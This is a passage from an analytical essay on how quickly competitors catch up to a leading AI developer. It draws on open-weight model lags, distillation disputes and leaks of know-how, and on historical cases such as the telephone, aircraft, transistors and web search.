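Yudkowsky's closest example of know-how that only one company had was DeepMind's protein program, AlphaFold 2. DeepMind demonstrated its accuracy in November 2020, at a contest in which teams predict protein structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. DeepMind gave only an outline of its method there. A University of Washington group led by David Baker used that outline to build RoseTTAFold, released in June 2021. RoseTTAFold was less accurate than AlphaFold 2 but well ahead of earlier programs. Until then, DeepMind had gone about seven months without a close competitor. It published its full method and code in July, two months before Yudkowsky and Christiano's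 debate. Nobody can say how long the remaining gap in accuracy would have lasted if DeepMind had published nothing more.

DeepMind was less open with AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including drugs. *Nature* published the paper in May 2024 without the code. Outsiders could use the program only through a website that limited their daily predictions and prohibited commercial use, while DeepMind's sister company Isomorphic Labs used it to design drugs. More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter of protest. DeepMind released the code in November 2024 and let academics apply for the weights.

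The start-up Chai Discovery released a model of similar accuracy about four months after DeepMind's paper, before DeepMind had released its code. Days after DeepMind released the code, researchers at MIT released another model, Boltz-1, which companies could use freely. Both teams could work from DeepMind's published description, so withholding the code delayed them by only a few months.

In February 2026 Isomorphic announced a system that it said was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on especially difficult predictions. Unlike with AlphaFold 3, it did not publish a description of how the system works, so competitors will probably need longer to match it.

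### Timing the leaders

Language models are easier to compare than most technologies because many people run them on the same standard tests, called benchmarks. The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 had the highest score for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. By June 2026 the lead had changed 17 times. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* gives the median stay at the top as about seven weeks. o1 had the second-longest stay, at just over three months.

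A company can replace its own top model and keep the lead. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, for example, beat GPT-5.4 Pro in April 2026, seven weeks after the older model came out. Companies also release new models more often than they used to, which shortens each model's time at the top. These figures are good evidence that no company has recently pulled far ahead with its public models, but weaker evidence about how quickly competitors learn one another's methods.

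The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private, measures imitation more directly. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated this lag for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. They took the best open-weight model available that day and found the last date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. The lag averaged four months, compared with three in an earlier Epoch estimate for January 2023 to October 2025.

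The result depends on what "clearly better" means. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, had an estimated score of 151.6, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. By those figures K2.6 had not yet caught up, but its true score could plausibly be anywhere from 148.4 to 159.3, so it may be just as good. Edwards and Emberson recalculated the scores many times from resampled data and counted an open-weight model as level if it won at least 5% of the comparisons. When they instead required its estimated score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months. The 5% rule favours imitators because a model can pass it more easily when its score is less certain.

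*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), examines one dangerous ability, hacking. AISI gave models 70 short hacking tasks and had them attack simulated company networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Zhipu released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On a 32-step network attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released almost seven months before it. AISI considered the network results weaker evidence because it had only a few such networks. It had found lags of six to ten months through most of 2025.

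More recent results on hacking don't show the gap closing further. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

The newest general figures are in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which uses a different index. For each open-weight model, he counted how many days earlier a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score.

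| Open-weight model | Weights released | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 |
| R1 (DeepSeek) | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 2026 | 175 |

The lag keeps growing until a better open-weight model appears. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model and 93 days behind.

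Open-weight models took 16 months to match GPT-4. Llama's 71-day lag is consistent with this because it is measured from the release of a better closed model, whose level Llama had also reached by July 2024. The 16-month figure is the relevant one for how long an ability remains private.

Even that figure overstates how long one company had the ability alone, because other closed developers usually match a leader before open-weight ones do. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, Anthropic had the best public model in late November 2026 and Moonshot had the best Chinese one, with OpenAI, Google and Meta all ranked between them.

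These results do not show a steady trend. The lag AISI measured shrank, the one Epoch AI measured grew slightly, and each estimate depends on a handful of models. Chinese companies make most of the strongest open-weight models, and Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Tom's Hardware reported that the Chinese lag might grow to nine months because the United States had restricted the rental of advanced chips and American developers had made their models harder to copy. A lag of this length would leave the leader without a competitor at its level throughout a takeoff of a few weeks, but not throughout one of two years.

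### Copying a model from its answers

Developers can learn from papers and from the people they hire. In mid-2025 Meta, whose models had fallen behind, hired several OpenAI researchers who had worked on o1. Its next major model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 and scored less than three points below GPT-5.4 Pro on Epoch AI's index. Meta was also spending heavily on computing power, so its improvement can't be credited to the new staff alone.

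Developers can also copy abilities from a competitor's product without knowing how the competitor made it. One way is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning generated by its R1 model, to teach smaller open-weight models to reason.

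According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax held over 13 million of them and DeepSeek about 150,000. In some of its requests, DeepSeek asked Claude to reconstruct the reasoning behind an answer. In others, it had Claude grade answers so that it could use the grades as rewards in training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours.

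If each of the sixteen million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, they would total 32 billion tokens, or about 0.2% of the 15 trillion that Meta used to train Llama 3. Distillation on this scale could not replace the main part of training, but it could still help a great deal afterwards, since DeepSeek's 800,000 examples were enough to improve models that had already been trained on general text.

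In July 2026 the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. The Straits Times' *White House accuses China’s Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI* reports that Michael Kratsios, the presidential science adviser, said Moonshot had built an internal system that switched between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic* reports that K3 had caused American technology shares to fall the week before. Moonshot released K3 only 37 days after Fable 5 became public, so Fable's answers could have influenced only the last stage of K3's training unless Moonshot had earlier access.

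Both accusers have an interest in the matter. Anthropic competes with these companies and supports limits on chip sales to China, and it argues that distillation makes those limits look less effective than they are. Several leading Chinese developers deny that they owe their progress to distillation. OpenAI had made a similar accusation against DeepSeek in January 2025. DeepSeek later said it had not deliberately trained R1 on OpenAI's answers, although the web pages in its data included some text written by OpenAI's models.

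A developer that distills another company's model may reproduce its abilities without learning how to build the original. A developer relying on distillation alone can therefore follow a leader but is unlikely to overtake it. Distillation also requires access to the original model, so a company can block it by keeping its best model private.

### Theft and the courts

American courts have dealt mainly with people accused of taking files. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google engineer of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied confidential documents about Google's AI chips and data centres to a personal account while working with Chinese technology companies. The documents concerned the machines that train models, so the case gives little idea of how quickly training methods leak.

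Elon Musk's xAI sued a former engineer in August 2025, alleging that he had taken secrets about its Grok models before he was due to join OpenAI. The next month it sued OpenAI itself, alleging that OpenAI had recruited several xAI employees to obtain trade secrets. A federal judge dismissed the complaint against OpenAI in February 2026 but allowed xAI to revise it. She found that xAI had described what its former employees did without adequately alleging that OpenAI had encouraged them or used the secrets. A company in xAI's position may be able to act against someone who downloads files, but it will have more trouble stopping a competitor that simply hires people who know a lot.

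### Less publishing

Developers have responded by publishing less, as OpenAI had already done with GPT-4. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was delaying generative AI papers by six months if it considered them strategically important, and that researchers needed more approvals to publish. One researcher could not imagine the company releasing the transformer papers the same way now. Business Insider reported that month that DeepMind used non-compete agreements of up to a year for some staff in Britain, where courts can enforce them.

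Developers of open-weight models have also become more cautious about releasing weights. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* summarises a September 2026 analysis by the research firm RedMonk, which found that companies were waiting longer between announcing a model and releasing its weights. Meta released Llama 2's weights on the day it announced the model, released those of its largest Llama 3 model after 96 days, and never released those of its largest Llama 4 model. Its newer model, Muse Spark, is closed. Moonshot attached stricter terms to Kimi K3 than to K2, and Alibaba restricts commercial use of its largest Qwen model. RedMonk thought that companies used to delay releases mainly for safety reviews but increasingly did so for commercial reasons.

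If publication helped competitors as much as the transformer and AlphaFold cases suggest, restrictions on publishing may mean that competitors take longer to catch up than they did in the past. This effect will probably take time to appear, because most developers still build on methods that came out before the restrictions.

### Whether benchmarks flatter imitators

An imitator can train its models specifically to do well on public benchmarks. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on benchmarks with private questions, which suggests that its four-month estimate of the lag is too low. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on one of its less conventional tests, which consists of questions about photographs of partly assembled IKEA furniture.

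Old benchmarks can also make models look closer in ability than they are. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that every benchmark suits a particular period and that using the same set for all years is a mistake. Once the leading models score nearly full marks, a benchmark can't measure further improvement. They also claim that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, despite its scores. This is probably an exaggeration. They are more impressed by GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, which they think can do many of the programming tasks that earn Anthropic its revenue.

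An average score can also hide a missing ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by UK AISI and its American counterpart CAISI, covers 41 tasks that involve attacking a part of the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32% overall, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%, but it never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious kind of success. The strongest models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. This supports Yudkowsky's argument that having most of a technology may bring little of its power, although K3 did complete the 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts.

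However, AISI probably underestimated open-weight models slightly, because it did not adjust its tests to get the best out of them. Better tests would probably still add a few months to the public lags, but nothing in these results suggests that they would add years.

### Models that outsiders have not seen

The public record starts when a company releases a model, which may be long after it has built one. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before releasing it. But its competitors also test models before release, so the true lead is

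public lag + leader's delay − competitor's delay.

GPT-4's public lead lasted about 12 months, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus. OpenAI had GPT-4 for seven months before releasing it. If Anthropic had Claude 3 Opus for two months before release, OpenAI's true lead was about 17 months (12 + 7 − 2). If both companies had waited equally long, the true lead would also have been about 12 months.

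OpenAI may also have had its reasoning method well before o1-preview. Reuters reported in November 2023 that some OpenAI researchers were excited about a project called Q*, and later that Q* had become the project behind o1. R1 came 14 months after the first report, compared with four months after o1-preview. The longer figure probably overstates OpenAI's lead, since Q* was at an early stage in 2023 and DeepSeek published related work within three months of the first report.

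Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, could write complete attacks on software by itself. Anthropic therefore gave it only to trusted organisations that could use it to find and repair weaknesses. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, and the two models may not be equally good at it. Still, a competitor developed this kind of ability within months, even though Anthropic had limited access to its own model.

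However, Anthropic had announced what Mythos Preview could do, so competitors knew the ability was possible. A company that kept such a model secret and used it only internally would probably hold its lead longer, because competitors would have none of its answers to copy and less reason to look for the method.

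## New technologies led by new companies, and those led by established ones

In most of the famous cases where a new company beat a rich, established one, several people had the idea, and the winner got ahead for some other reason, such as a broad patent or a cheaper way of manufacturing. If new companies usually won because they knew something nobody else did, a small AI developer that pulled ahead would probably hold a secret too, which would support the view that one developer will have the key knowledge.

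To compare the cases, it helps to ask who had the idea, who led the early market, who led about twenty years later, and what the established companies did.

### The telephone

Alexander Graham Bell applied for his telephone patent on 14 February 1876. The engineer Elisha Gray filed a notice of a similar invention the same day. Bell's main insight was that speech needs a continuous current that varies with the sound, whereas a telegraph switches its current on and off. In the early 1860s, the German scientist Philipp Reis had sent musical tones along a wire with a device that worked like a telegraph. *Who Invented the Telephone?* (Beauchamp, 2010) explains that Reis's device could carry speech after a small adjustment and with very careful handling.

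Bell's backers formed a company in the summer of 1877. Western Union, which dominated the telegraph business, entered the telephone business within months. According to the Thomas A. Edison Papers' *American Speaking Telephone Company*, an agreement that November combined Gray's telephone patents with Thomas Edison's under a Western Union subsidiary. Western Union already had poles and wires across the country, and Edison had designed a better transmitter than Bell's. Beauchamp reports that Western Union's telephone business soon overtook Bell's licensees in New York and Chicago.

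Bell's company sued in the autumn of 1878, and the two sides settled on 10 November 1879, before any court had ruled. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Patent Scope, Not Invention, Decided the American Telephone Market*, Western Union left the telephone business and handed over its exchanges in 55 cities in return for 20% of Bell's telephone rental revenue for 17 years. Western Union probably settled only partly because it feared losing in court. The financier Jay Gould was building a competing telegraph network that year, and Western Union wanted to defend its main business. Hochfelder (2002), in *Constructing an Industrial Divide*, adds that historians often cite two documents in which Western Union's side conceded that Bell's patents were valid, but overlook its claim in the same documents to have strong patents of its own.

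The patent became much more powerful after Western Union left. In 1881 a federal judge in Boston ruled that Bell had discovered "a new art", so his rights covered sending speech by electricity with any equipment, including transmitters that others had invented. Bell's company filed about 600 suits, and in 1888 the Supreme Court upheld the patents by four votes to three. The company was still the largest in the telephone business twenty years after the settlement, although thousands of competing exchanges opened once the patents expired in the 1890s.

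This protection was far stronger than what managers in the later surveys reported for most patents. Bell's company had the market to itself for more than a decade, although many other people knew how to build a telephone.

There is little good evidence for the popular story that Western Union failed to foresee any of this and, in 1876, refused when Bell's side offered it his patents for $100,000. American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight* (2026) presents the refusal as the worst decision in American business history. Many writers quote a scornful committee memo as proof, but Wondermark's *True Stuff* traces the memo to a 1968 engineering journal, whose contributor had pieced it together from two versions that engineers were passing around. The price comes from Bell's assistant, Thomas Watson, who recalled it almost forty years later.

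The archives don't settle whether Western Union ever refused an offer. Hochfelder notes that letters by Gardiner Hubbard, Bell's main backer, suggest negotiations between October 1876 and December 1877, while Western Union's own letter books contain no record of any before February 1878. In January 1878, Hubbard wrote that he doubted anyone could make a valuable instrument under the 1876 patent, and that the useful features were in Bell's 1877 patent. So if Western Union did turn down the first patent, its opinion of the patent was similar to Hubbard's, even though he was the one selling it.

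Western Union certainly paid for telephone patents soon afterwards. Thomas A. Edison Papers' *Agreement, Western Union, Thomas Alva Edison* summarises a contract under which the company bought Edison's American rights in 1878 for $6,000 a year over 17 years. The total of $102,000 was slightly more than the price it supposedly refused to pay Bell.

### Aircraft

The Wright brothers came much closer than Bell to having the key knowledge to themselves. In October 1905 their third powered aeroplane stayed in the air for 39 minutes, and nobody else managed even one minute until November 1907. Other builders had engines and wings, but the Wrights had also worked out how to balance and turn an aeroplane by twisting the wings and moving the rudder at the same time.

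They protected this lead with a patent, which the US Patent Office granted in May 1906, and with secrecy. They stopped flying for two and a half years and would not let customers see the aeroplane before signing a contract. In August 1908 Wilbur Wright finally flew in public, in France, and European builders could see how well his controls worked. Less than a year later, Louis Blériot flew across the English Channel in an aeroplane of his own design.

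The Wright brothers formed a manufacturing company in 1909, but Glenn Curtiss, who had started out making motorcycles, soon had the leading American aircraft business. European builders were further ahead. When the United States entered the First World War in 1917, its airmen had to fly European designs in combat, except for naval crews who used Curtiss flying boats.

Historians disagree about whether the Wrights' lawsuits held back American aviation. The Wrights sued Curtiss, and an appeal court confirmed their victory on 13 January 1914. The usual account, which Time repeats, is that years of litigation stunted American aviation. Conversable Economist's *After the Wright Brothers, Why Did US Mostly Lose the Airplane Market?* (2015) quotes the historian Tom Crouch, who found little solid evidence that the suits had done serious harm. Crouch pointed instead to a congressional study of what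 countries spent on aviation between 1908 and 1913. Germany had spent $28 million. The United States had spent $435,000 and ranked thirteenth, behind Chile and Greece.

*The myth of the early aviation patent hold-up* (Katznelson and Howells, 2015) goes further and argues that patents did not obstruct American manufacturers at all. Their research summary, *How the US government invented and exploited the "patent troll" hold-up myth* (Oxford University Press, 2014), says that the Wrights licensed their patent early and never used their court victory to stop Curtiss from manufacturing. Patent Progress' *Yes, The Aviation Industry Was Nearly Derailed by the Wright Brothers' Patent* (2015) disputes one of their main claims. The suits may well have discouraged some investors, but Germany spent about 64 times as much on aviation as the United States, so American builders would probably have fallen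 behind anyway.

In 1917 the US government pressed aircraft manufacturers into a patent pool, whose members could use one another's patents for a set fee. *The Wright/Smithsonian Controversy* reports that Wright-Martin, which then owned the Wright patent, wanted a 5% royalty and that officials proposed 1.25%. Wilbur Wright had died in 1912, and Orville had already sold his interest.

In 1929, twenty years after the Wrights started manufacturing, their company's successor merged with Curtiss's to form Curtiss-Wright, one of the largest American aircraft companies. Boeing and Douglas, which had also started as aircraft makers, led the market for airliners in the 1930s. Few established manufacturers did well in aviation. Ford, for example, bought a small aircraft company in 1925 and built about 200 three-engined aeroplanes, but left the business in 1933.

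Yudkowsky used the Wright Flyer as an example of a small project that found what a large field had missed, and the Wrights' experience from 1905 to 1908 supports this view. It also suggests that such a lead may be hard to turn into money. The Wrights could keep their method secret only while they did not fly, but they could sell very few aeroplanes without demonstrating one in flight.

### Cars

Henry Ford entered an industry that already had many companies. Karl Benz had patented a petrol-driven car in Germany in 1886, and French companies led the market in the 1890s. The company Ransom Olds founded was the largest American carmaker in the first years of the 20th century. Ford had already left two unsuccessful car ventures when he started the Ford Motor Company in June 1903. By 1909, more than 200 American companies were making cars.

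Ford's advantage was in manufacturing. The company introduced the Model T in 1908 at $850. In 1913 its engineers began moving the chassis past a line of workers who each did one small job, and within about a year they had cut the labour needed to assemble one from roughly twelve and a half hours to an hour and a half. The car's price fell below $300 in the 1920s. Twenty years after its founding, Ford was making about half of all American cars.

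Ford hardly tried to keep the moving assembly line secret. It let two journalists study the factory in detail, and they published a book about it in 1915. Competitors adopted the method over the following years, but Ford stayed ahead for some time because it sold far more cars than anyone else and could spread the cost of special machinery over them.

Companies from older industries had mixed results. Studebaker, a large wagon maker, switched to cars and made them until the 1960s. William Durant was running one of the country's largest carriage businesses when he took over the carmaker Buick in 1904. Four years later he founded General Motors, which overtook Ford in the late 1920s. Most carriage makers never became important carmakers.

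A patent could have changed who controlled the industry. In 1879 George Selden, a patent lawyer who had not built a working car, applied for a patent on a vehicle with a petrol engine. He repeatedly amended the application, which delayed the grant until 1895, when the industry was just beginning. A patent's term then ran from the date of the grant, so the delay did not shorten it. An association of carmakers later used the patent to collect a royalty of 1.25% of each car's price and to decide who could have a licence. Ford had no licence, and the patent's owners sued him in 1903.

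They won in 1909, but Ford appealed. In January 1911 the higher court ruled that the patent was valid but covered only cars with a type of engine that almost nobody used. Judges had read Bell's patent so broadly that it covered other people's inventions. If the court had read Selden's as broadly, established carmakers could have decided who was allowed to compete, at least until the patent expired in 1912.

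### Semiconductors

By the 1940s Bell's start-up had become an established company, AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system. Physicists at its research arm, Bell Labs, invented the transistor in December 1947. Transistors switch and amplify electric current, as vacuum tubes did, but they are smaller and more reliable. AT&T held the patents and probably had the best research laboratory in the world, but it never led the open market for transistors.

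AT&T gave other companies a great deal of help in making transistors. The US government had sued in 1949 to break up AT&T, and the company's managers were reluctant to draw attention to its power by charging a lot for licences. *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2021) describes a nine-day course in April 1952, at which more than 100 people from almost 40 companies learned how transistors worked and how to make them. Afterwards, over 30 companies bought licences, each paying an advance of $25,000 against future royalties. Bell Labs also published the course material, so the licensees received much of the know-how that a patent leaves out. Some of its engineers hoped AT&T would benefit from other companies' improvements.

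Nagler and colleagues estimated the effect by counting how often other companies' later patents cited AT&T's transistor patents. They compared this with citations to patents of the same age and field that had been cited equally often before 1952. After licensing began, yearly citations to the transistor patents rose by about 135% of the comparison group's average. Eliminating royalties in 1956 made little further difference, which suggests that access and teaching mattered more than price. The comparison is imperfect because no other patents of the period were really like the transistor patents. Some of the extra citations may also come from inventions that would have been made anyway, only later.

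The 1956 cut came from the consent decree that settled the government's case. AT&T kept its factories and telephone companies but had to license its 7,820 existing patents free to nearly everyone and stay out of industries other than telecommunications. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues found in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2017) that other companies' citations to these patents rose by 17% over the next five years. The rise was 32% among start-ups and individual inventors and about 6% among large, old companies.

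There was no such increase in telephone equipment, the industry the government had been trying to open up. AT&T's local telephone companies still bought their equipment from AT&T's own factories, so a competitor with free access to the patents had almost nobody to sell to. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) reached the same conclusion in the published version of the study. This conclusion fits Teece's argument that an idea is worth little to a company that can't obtain the other things it needs.

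The first companies to make transistors in quantity included established makers of vacuum tubes and radios, such as RCA, General Electric and Raytheon. They had money, customers and research laboratories, but by the late 1950s they had fallen behind Texas Instruments, a newcomer that had begun by using seismic equipment to look for oil. Texas Instruments bought a licence to make transistors, hired Gordon Teal from Bell Labs in 1952, and sold the first commercial silicon transistors in 1954.

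Other know-how spread when employees left. William Shockley, one of the transistor's three inventors, left Bell Labs and started a company in California. In 1957 eight of his staff left to form Fairchild Semiconductor, which developed a much better way of making transistors on a flat piece of silicon. Robert Noyce of Fairchild and Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments separately invented the integrated circuit, which puts several components on one chip. Kilby had learned about transistors on Bell's course. Noyce and Gordon Moore, another of the eight, left Fairchild in 1968 to found Intel.

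Twenty years after the first licences, Texas Instruments was the largest chipmaker, and Motorola, an established maker of radios, was among its main competitors. Intel became the largest only in the early 1990s. Watzinger and colleagues quote Moore as saying that the 1949 suit allowed independent chip companies to get started. None of these companies began with an idea that only it had, because AT&T had been willing to sell the basic knowledge to almost anyone. The decree barred AT&T from selling chips on the open market, so it is a poor example of an established company that failed to keep up.

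### Insulin from bacteria

Genentech, founded in San Francisco in 1976, is often credited with starting the biotechnology industry. Its basic technique came from two universities. In 1973 Herbert Boyer of the University of California and Stanley Cohen of Stanford showed how to put a chosen gene into bacteria, which then copy it as they multiply. If the gene carries the instructions for a human protein, the bacteria may be able to make it. Boyer co-founded Genentech with the investor Robert Swanson, but Stanford and the University of California patented the technique and licensed it to hundreds of companies.

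At least two other groups, at Harvard and at Boyer's own university, were trying to make insulin this way. They worked with genes from living cells, so strict safety rules applied once they turned to human genes. Genentech and its partners at the City of Hope hospital in California built the insulin genes from chemicals, so the rules did not delay them. In August 1978 they produced human insulin, and Genentech signed a contract with the drug company Eli Lilly within days.

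Lilly already sold most of the insulin in the United States, extracting it from the organs of pigs and cattle. It had factories, salespeople and experience getting drugs approved, and Genentech had almost none of these. Lilly manufactured the new insulin, won approval for it in 1982 and paid Genentech a royalty on sales. Twenty years later Lilly still led the American insulin market, and its main competitor worldwide was Novo Nordisk, a Danish company that had also been making insulin since the 1920s.

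Genentech did well from other drugs that it sold itself, but the Swiss drug company Roche bought a majority stake in it in 1990. Whether a new company led here depends on what counts as the technology. Genentech was ahead in using genes to make drugs, but the companies that had led insulin sales for decades continued to do so.

### Web search

Google, like Ford, was a late entrant. When Larry Page and Sergey Brin founded it in September 1998, web users could already use AltaVista, Excite, Lycos, Infoseek and several other search engines. Most of these ranked pages largely by the words they contained, so website owners could move their pages up the results by repeating popular words.

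Page and Brin also used the links between pages. Their method, PageRank, treats a link as a recommendation and gives more weight to recommendations from pages that are themselves highly recommended. In the version they published, each page has the score

score = (1 − *d*) + *d* × (sum of each linking page's score ÷ its number of links).

They usually set *d* to 0.85. Suppose a page has only one incoming link, from a page with a score of 6 that links to three pages. Each of the three receives a share of 2, so the first page scores 0.15 + 0.85 × 2 = 1.85. A computer has to repeat the calculation many times because each score depends on others.

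Google's founders described all this in a conference paper in April 1998, before the company existed. Jon Kleinberg, a computer scientist, developed another way of ranking pages by their links at about the same time, and Robin Li, who later co-founded the Chinese search company Baidu, had built a search engine that used links in 1996. Stanford owned the patent on PageRank and licensed it exclusively to Google, but competitors were free to use links in other ways and soon did. Google's other important idea, selling advertisements beside the results by auction, came partly from a competitor, GoTo.com. Google later gave Yahoo, which had bought that company, 2.7 million of its shares to settle a patent dispute.

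The established companies mostly had other priorities. The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation had built AltaVista partly to show off its machines. Yahoo, the most popular website of the period, hired Google to provide its search results in 2000 and used it until 2004. Microsoft also relied on other companies' search technology until about then. Meanwhile, Google used what people searched for and clicked on to improve its results, in ways it did not publish.

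Twenty years after its founding, Google handled about 90% of the world's searches. By then it was protected by more than good results. In 2021 it paid Apple and other companies more than $26 billion, mostly to be the default search engine. A federal judge ruled in 2024 that it had illegally used such agreements to maintain a monopoly.

### Computers, where the start-up lost

J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly had about as good a start as any founders in these histories. They led the design of ENIAC, a giant electronic calculator, at the University of Pennsylvania, which showed it to the public in February 1946. They resigned the next month in a dispute over patent rights and set up what became the Eckert-Mauchly Computer Corporation to build a commercial machine, UNIVAC.

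Their ideas were already spreading. In June 1945 the mathematician John von Neumann had written a report on the group's next computer, which would store its program and data in the same memory. A colleague sent copies to other researchers, and in the summer of 1946 the university taught the design to visitors from other institutions. Teams in Manchester and Cambridge had working computers of this kind in 1948 and 1949, before the company delivered a UNIVAC.

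The company's more urgent problem was money. It had agreed to fixed prices far below the cost of development, and in October 1949 its main backer died in an air crash. It looked for a buyer, and Remington Rand, which made typewriters and other office machines, took it over in February 1950. When the US Census Bureau accepted the first UNIVAC in March 1951, the start-up that developed it already belonged to an established company.

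IBM, another office-machine company, was behind at this point. Most of its business was machines that sorted and counted punched cards. But it leased these to thousands of offices, and its salespeople and repair staff already knew the customers who might want a computer. It also had military contracts that paid for much of its research. IBM delivered its first large electronic computer for general sale in 1953, and by the middle of the decade it had overtaken Remington Rand. It built almost 2,000 of a cheaper model, the 650, which worked well with the card equipment customers already had, while Remington Rand built 46 of the original UNIVAC.

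In the early 1970s IBM had roughly 70% of the American market for large computers. Eckert and Mauchly's patent did little to help their successors. In 1973 a judge ruled it invalid, partly because he found that some of the ideas had come from John Atanasoff, a physicist who had built an earlier electronic calculator in Iowa.

As with EMI's scanner, customers needed a lot of support, and companies that already provided it had an advantage. IBM lost much of that advantage when computers became small enough to sell to other kinds of customers. Digital Equipment Corporation, founded in 1957, led the market for smaller machines in the 1960s, and new companies such as Apple sold personal computers for several years before IBM introduced one in 1981.

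### Owning the idea and leading the market

None of the companies that led these markets twenty years later was the only one that understood the basic idea. Gray and Edison could build telephones, hundreds of companies could build cars, and Texas Instruments had bought its starting knowledge from AT&T. Bell came closest to owning an entire technology, but it did so by winning in court. The Wrights were the only ones who had the essential method for several years, but they lost the lead soon after they began to sell it.

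A new AI developer's success would therefore be weak evidence that it held a secret. The developer might have better chips, cheaper production or a product that customers find easier to use. The histories also give little support to the assumption that many companies will share a market once many people know the idea behind it. Bell, Google and IBM each dominated a technology that others understood.

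These cases are weak evidence of how often new companies win. People remember them because the companies became famous, and a contest between a small company and a giant makes a better story than an established company's successful new product. The chemical company DuPont was well over a century old when it announced nylon in 1938, and it led that market for decades, but writers on start-ups have little reason to mention it. People also forget the new companies that failed, such as the People's Telephone Company, which claimed that a Pennsylvania mechanic had invented the telephone before Bell, and most of the carmakers that competed with Ford.

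The stories can change as people retell them, as the invented Western Union memo shows. The choice of dates also affects the comparison. Ford looks like a lasting leader in 1923 but not in 1933, and Intel hardly appears in a comparison that stops in 1972. The last column of the table therefore gives the position about twenty years after the new product or company arrived, which is not always the position today.

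| Technology | Who had the idea | What established companies did | Early market leader | Leader about 20 years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | Bell, Gray and others | Western Union competed, then left under the 1879 settlement | Western Union in some large cities, then Bell | Bell |
| Aircraft | The Wrights, with the best controls until 1908 | Mostly stayed out; Ford tried and left | European builders; Curtiss in the United States | Curtiss-Wright among the largest in the United States |
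| Cars | Benz and other European inventors | Some carriage makers switched to cars | French companies; Olds in the United States | Ford |
| Semiconductors | Bell Labs | AT&T sold licences; tube makers competed | Tube and radio makers | Texas Instruments |
| Insulin from bacteria | University scientists; Genentech made the first human insulin | Lilly hired Genentech, then made and sold the product | Lilly | Lilly in the United States |
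| Web search | Many; Page and Brin, Kleinberg and Li each used links | Yahoo and Microsoft relied on outside suppliers | Yahoo, AltaVista and others | Google |
| Computers | Eckert, Mauchly, von Neumann and others | Remington Rand bought the start-up; IBM built its own machines | Remington Rand | IBM |

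## Why established companies lose or keep the lead

Some researchers have studied how often new companies win by first choosing a set of products and then looking up who made them. They found no general advantage for either new or established companies. Economists and management researchers have also tried to explain why established companies sometimes fall behind, and in most of their explanations the winner doesn't need secret knowledge.

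### The first to sell and the first to grow

*Pioneer Advantage* (Golder and Tellis, 1993) examined what became of pioneers, the first companies to sell a new kind of product. Earlier surveys had found that pioneers held about 30% of their markets. But companies that had failed could not answer a survey, and in one of the main databases 52% of companies called themselves pioneers, including several competitors in the same market. Golder and Tellis instead read books and articles written as close as possible to the time each product appeared. They covered 50 product categories, but the main results come from only 36, because in the other 14, such as soap and tea, the product was too old for anyone to identify the first seller.

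Of the 36 pioneers, 17 (47%) had stopped selling under their original brand, and only four (11%) led their markets. The pioneers' average market share was 10%. Of the companies that led when sales first began to grow quickly, more than half still led and only 8% had failed. On average, these companies had entered 13 years after the pioneer, or five years for products introduced since the Second World War. Chux, for example, sold disposable nappies from 1950, but the market leader was Procter & Gamble, which entered in 1961.

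A delay that long usually gives competitors time to learn what a product is and roughly how it works. Golder and Tellis thought the early leaders succeeded because they recognised an opportunity and committed a lot of money to it.

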